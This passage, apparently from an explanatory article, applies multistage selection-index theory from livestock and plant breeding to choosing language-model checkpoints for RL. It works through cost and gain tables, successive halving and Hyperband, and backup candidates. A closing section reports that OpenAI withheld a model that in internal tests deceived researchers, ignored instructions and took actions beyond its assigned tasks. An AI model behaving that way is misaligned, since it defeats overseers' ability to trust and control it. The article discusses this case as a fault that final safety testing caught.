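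Xu and Muir avoided the problem by requiring each index to have zero correlation with the earlier ones. The first cut then leaves the second index's distribution unchanged, and a short calculation gives the cut-offs for any number of stages. This requirement somewhat reduces the gain from selection. In the checkpoint example, a decorrelated index would rank the four finished models by how far each one exceeded the result predicted from its early score. Selecting on this index could reject the model with the highest final score in favor of one that started lower and improved more. The expected gain from both cuts together is 4.1 points with the decorrelated index and 4.2 with the unrestricted one.

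Cerón-Rojas, Toledo and Crossa (2019), in *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory*, compared the unrestricted ("optimum") index with the decorrelated one on one real and one simulated dataset, with targets for how much individual traits should change. They recommend the optimum index because it predicted gains more accurately. A developer with only two or three stages has little reason to accept the decorrelated index's loss, since a simulation can find good cut-offs in seconds.

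### What early culling costs

Xu and Muir calculated how much gain a breeder of Rhode Island Red chickens would lose by culling early. The breeder wants the best 20% of birds on four traits: age at first egg, rate of laying, body weight and egg weight. Age at first egg is known before the others.

| Procedure | Predicted gain in total merit |
|---|---|
| Measure all four traits, then select once | 63.8 |
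| Cull on age at first egg, then on all four traits | 57.2 |
| Add one trait at a time, in four stages | 52.6 |

The two-stage procedure discards 46% of the birds before the breeder measures the other three traits, and still achieves 90% of the gain. Part of the missing 10% comes from decorrelating the indices, so culling early probably loses less than 10%. The four-stage procedure has no advantage here because the last three traits become available at the same time and cost about the same to measure.

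A second example, with White Leghorn hens, includes costs. Weighing a bird costs 16.7 cents, recording its eggs 179 cents and measuring its feed 250 cents. The breeder again keeps 20%.

| Procedure | Cost per bird | Expected gain per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, eggs and feed for every bird | 446¢ | 31.0¢ |
| Weight and eggs for every bird | 196¢ | 30.9¢ |
| Weight for every bird, eggs for the best 45% | 96¢ | 19.8¢ |

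The most expensive measurement adds almost nothing, because the other two already identify nearly the same birds. A developer can look for the same redundancy by checking how often an expensive evaluation has changed which checkpoint the team chose.

The third procedure yields the most gain for each cent spent, but it sacrifices more than a third of the gain. Xu and Muir caution that maximizing gain per cent is the wrong goal for a company that sells breeding stock, because each improvement is passed on to many descendants. The same objection applies to a widely used model. Its developer should count the benefit to all its users, and a few more RL runs may be cheap compared with that benefit.

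Cunningham compared selection procedures using pig data from Hazel's original work on the selection index, and Xie and Xu's *Restricted multistage selection indices* later reworked the example. The breeder keeps 6% of the animals overall. Cunningham's two-stage procedure had a fixed first cut-off that lets through about 11% of a normal distribution, and its gain was 7.87. Xie and Xu searched for the best first cut-off, which lets through 6.6%, and obtained a gain of 8.08. This large change in the first cut-off raised the gain by less than 3%.

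Xie and Xu also showed how to hold a trait constant through every stage. In a three-stage version, holding the pigs' market score constant reduced the total gain from 7.64 to 5.82. A breeder can start the restriction at a later stage if the trait can't be measured earlier. This would suit a safety test that works only on models that can already hold a conversation.

### Four RL runs for twenty checkpoints

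In the checkpoint example, the team could send only the top scorer on to RL, or it could use all four runs on the top four scorers and keep the best finished model. The top four's early scores average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, which adds 1.33 × √0.5 × 0.6 × 3, or 1.7 points. Choosing the best of them after RL adds the 2.5 points calculated above, for a total of 4.2. If the four checkpoints were chosen at random, the only gain would come from choosing the best one after RL, which adds 1.03 × √0.8 × 3, or 2.8 points.

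The table extends this to other numbers of runs and to a between-stage correlation of −0.4. It shows the expected final gain over a checkpoint picked at random and trained without further selection.

| RL runs | Top scorers, correlation 0.6 | Top scorers, correlation −0.4 | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | +3.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +4.2 | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| 8 | +4.7 | +2.9 | +3.8 |
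| 20 | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

The first few extra runs help most. At a correlation of 0.6, the second run adds 1.1 points, while the last twelve together add only 0.3. Extra runs also protect against a misleading early score. At a correlation of −0.4, sending only the top scorer is clearly worse than picking one checkpoint at random, but sending the top two is about as good, because the final test can rule out the worse one.

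With four runs, the top scorers beat a random four if the correlation is positive and lose to them if it is negative. A team that doesn't know the sign can split its runs, sending the top two and two others chosen at random:

| Checkpoints given an RL run | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation −0.4 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four | +4.2 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| Top two and two at random | +3.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
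| Four at random | +2.8 | +2.8 | +2.8 |

When the two correlations are equally likely, the split does slightly better than sending the top four or a random four, because the team can keep whichever kind of checkpoint turns out better after RL. If these were the only two possible correlations, the split would be best whenever the chance of the positive one was between about a third and two-thirds. Above that range, sending the top four would be best, and below it, sending a random four would be.

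The more uncertain the correlation between proxy scores and final performance, the more candidates a team should carry forward, including some picked at random. Kang and colleagues measured clearly positive correlations for mathematics after SFT, which is a good reason to send top scorers. When the proxy is a toxicity score before DPO, the 4chan experiment is a good reason to include other checkpoints too.

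Random picks also help a team estimate the correlation between early and final scores. Two are too few to estimate it well in one release, but two in each of ten releases give the team 20 pairs of scores without restriction of range. These pairs are useful only if the later training stays similar from one release to the next.

These figures are based on the assumption that final values change linearly with early scores. If the highest early scores come from overtrained checkpoints, the top four may all fail, and candidates from the middle of the range are then worth more than the table shows. In the tool-use experiment, sending both the 8-pass and 16-pass checkpoints to RL would have been enough to avoid ending up with only a collapsed run.

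### Dividing a fixed budget between stages

The number of stages is also a choice. J. C. Young (not the S. S. Y. Young who worked on indices) studied how to find the best few of many plant varieties with a fixed amount of land for trials in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Screening Procedures* (1968). Testing more varieties in a stage leaves less land for each, which makes the results noisier.

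Suppose the breeder wants the best 1% of varieties, and a single trial of every variety on all the land would have a reliability of 0.5. One stage then achieves 71% of the gain possible with perfect measurements. Two stages achieve 88%, because the land in the second trial is used only for promising varieties. Four stages achieve 93%, so the third and fourth add little.

How the breeder divides the land between stages matters little. A simple rule is to give each stage the same amount of land and keep the same share of varieties each time, which here means keeping 10% twice. This rule produced a gain only about 0.1% below the best J. C. Young found. Designs that gave the first stage anywhere from 30% to 80% of the land did almost as well, as long as the first cut was reasonable. The rule worked poorly only when the trials were extremely noisy.

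He also examined whether the second decision should use the first trial's results. Under the equal-split rule, including them with the right weight raised the gain by only 0.2%, because the second trial was ten times as accurate. When a breeder doesn't know the right weight, he suggests that ignoring the old results is probably better than weighting both trials equally. For a developer choosing among finished models, this favours relying on the final tests unless those tests are noisy.

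In J. C. Young's model, each variety has one true yield, which every stage measures. Early results can therefore mislead only because of noise, which planting more land always reduces. The equivalent assumption for checkpoints is a between-stage correlation of 1. When the correlation is lower, longer SFT tests still reduce only the noise, so more of the budget should go to RL runs.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

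Machine learning engineers use successive halving to choose settings such as the learning rate. They train many configurations briefly, keep the best half or third, train those for longer, and repeat. Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar applied it to this problem in 2016, and widely used tuning programs such as Optuna and Ray Tune include versions of it.

Suppose a full run takes 27 units of compute and a team has 27 configurations. It trains each of them for 1 unit, the best nine to 3 units, the best three to 9, and the best one to the end. If each run continues from its saved weights, the total is 27 + 18 + 18 + 18, or 81 units. Training every configuration to the end would take 729.

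The method works if rankings become reliable as training goes on. A configuration that learns slowly at first but finishes best may not survive the first cut, and a low learning rate can have exactly this effect. Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues designed Hyperband to reduce the risk. It repeats successive halving several times, with a different balance between the number of configurations and the length of the first round. With the same limit of 27 units, it would start:

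- 27 configurations at 1 unit each
- 12 at 3 units
- 6 at 9 units
- 4 at 27 units

In the last group, Hyperband trains four randomly drawn configurations to the end. This protects against misleading early scores, as the random checkpoints did in the previous example. The four groups use roughly equal compute, so this protection uses about a quarter of the compute budget.

Both methods were designed for a single training process with one objective. Training an SFT model for longer gives a better estimate of its quality at the end of SFT. But RL uses new data and a new objective, so even a perfect ranking at the end of SFT may not match the ranking after RL. A team that applied successive halving across the whole pipeline would make its largest cuts before RL, which could reorder the candidates.

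Successive halving makes more sense within the RL stage. With compute for four full runs, a team could start RL from eight checkpoints, stop the worst four after a quarter of the run, stop two more at the halfway point, and finish the last two. This uses the equivalent of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 full runs. If scores partway through RL predicted final scores perfectly, the team would get the full benefit of eight candidates. In the earlier example, the gain would be 4.7 points instead of 4.2 at a correlation of 0.6, and 2.9 instead of 1.5 at −0.4.

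In practice the benefit would be smaller, because scores partway through RL can mislead too. One checkpoint passed Aphale and Liu's check at step 150 but finished second worst. Safety may be harder to judge early than capability. For example, most of the improvement in Olmo 3's safety score came only when the team extended its RL run. A team that wants to stop runs early based on a safety score should first complete a few that it would have stopped, to see whether they finish worse.

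### Faults that appear only at the end

The last selection step is when the developer tests the finished model and decides whether to release it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety and had been planned for launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the reasons reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

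The final test worked here, since it stopped a model that was apparently more capable but less well behaved. But rejecting a model at this point means the developer has already paid for every stage of training. The case doesn't show that OpenAI chose the wrong checkpoint earlier, because the faults might have been detectable after SFT or might have developed during RL in every candidate.

A late rejection does less harm if the developer has other finished candidates in reserve. Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of a disqualifying fault that only the final tests reveal. A developer with one finished candidate has a 30% chance of having nothing to release. With four, the chance falls to 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, if the faults are independent.

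Candidates' failures often aren't independent, because candidates from the same pipeline share data, rewards and code. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault in something they all share, and each candidate separately has a 22% chance of a fault of its own. A single candidate fails about 30% of the time, and the chance that four candidates all fail is slightly over 10%. Adding more candidates of the same kind can't reduce that chance below 10%. Backup candidates are more useful if they differ in whatever is likely to cause the fault, such as the RL reward, even if their early scores are a little lower.

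Running some of the final alignment tests partway through RL can also save compute. Suppose 30% of candidates will turn out to have a fault, and an audit at the halfway point catches half of those without rejecting any sound ones. The team can then stop 15% of its runs halfway, which saves an average of 7.5% of a full run per candidate. The audit reduces total compute if it uses less than that per candidate. A released model would still need the full set of tests at the end, since in this example the other half of the faults appear, or become detectable, only after the audit.
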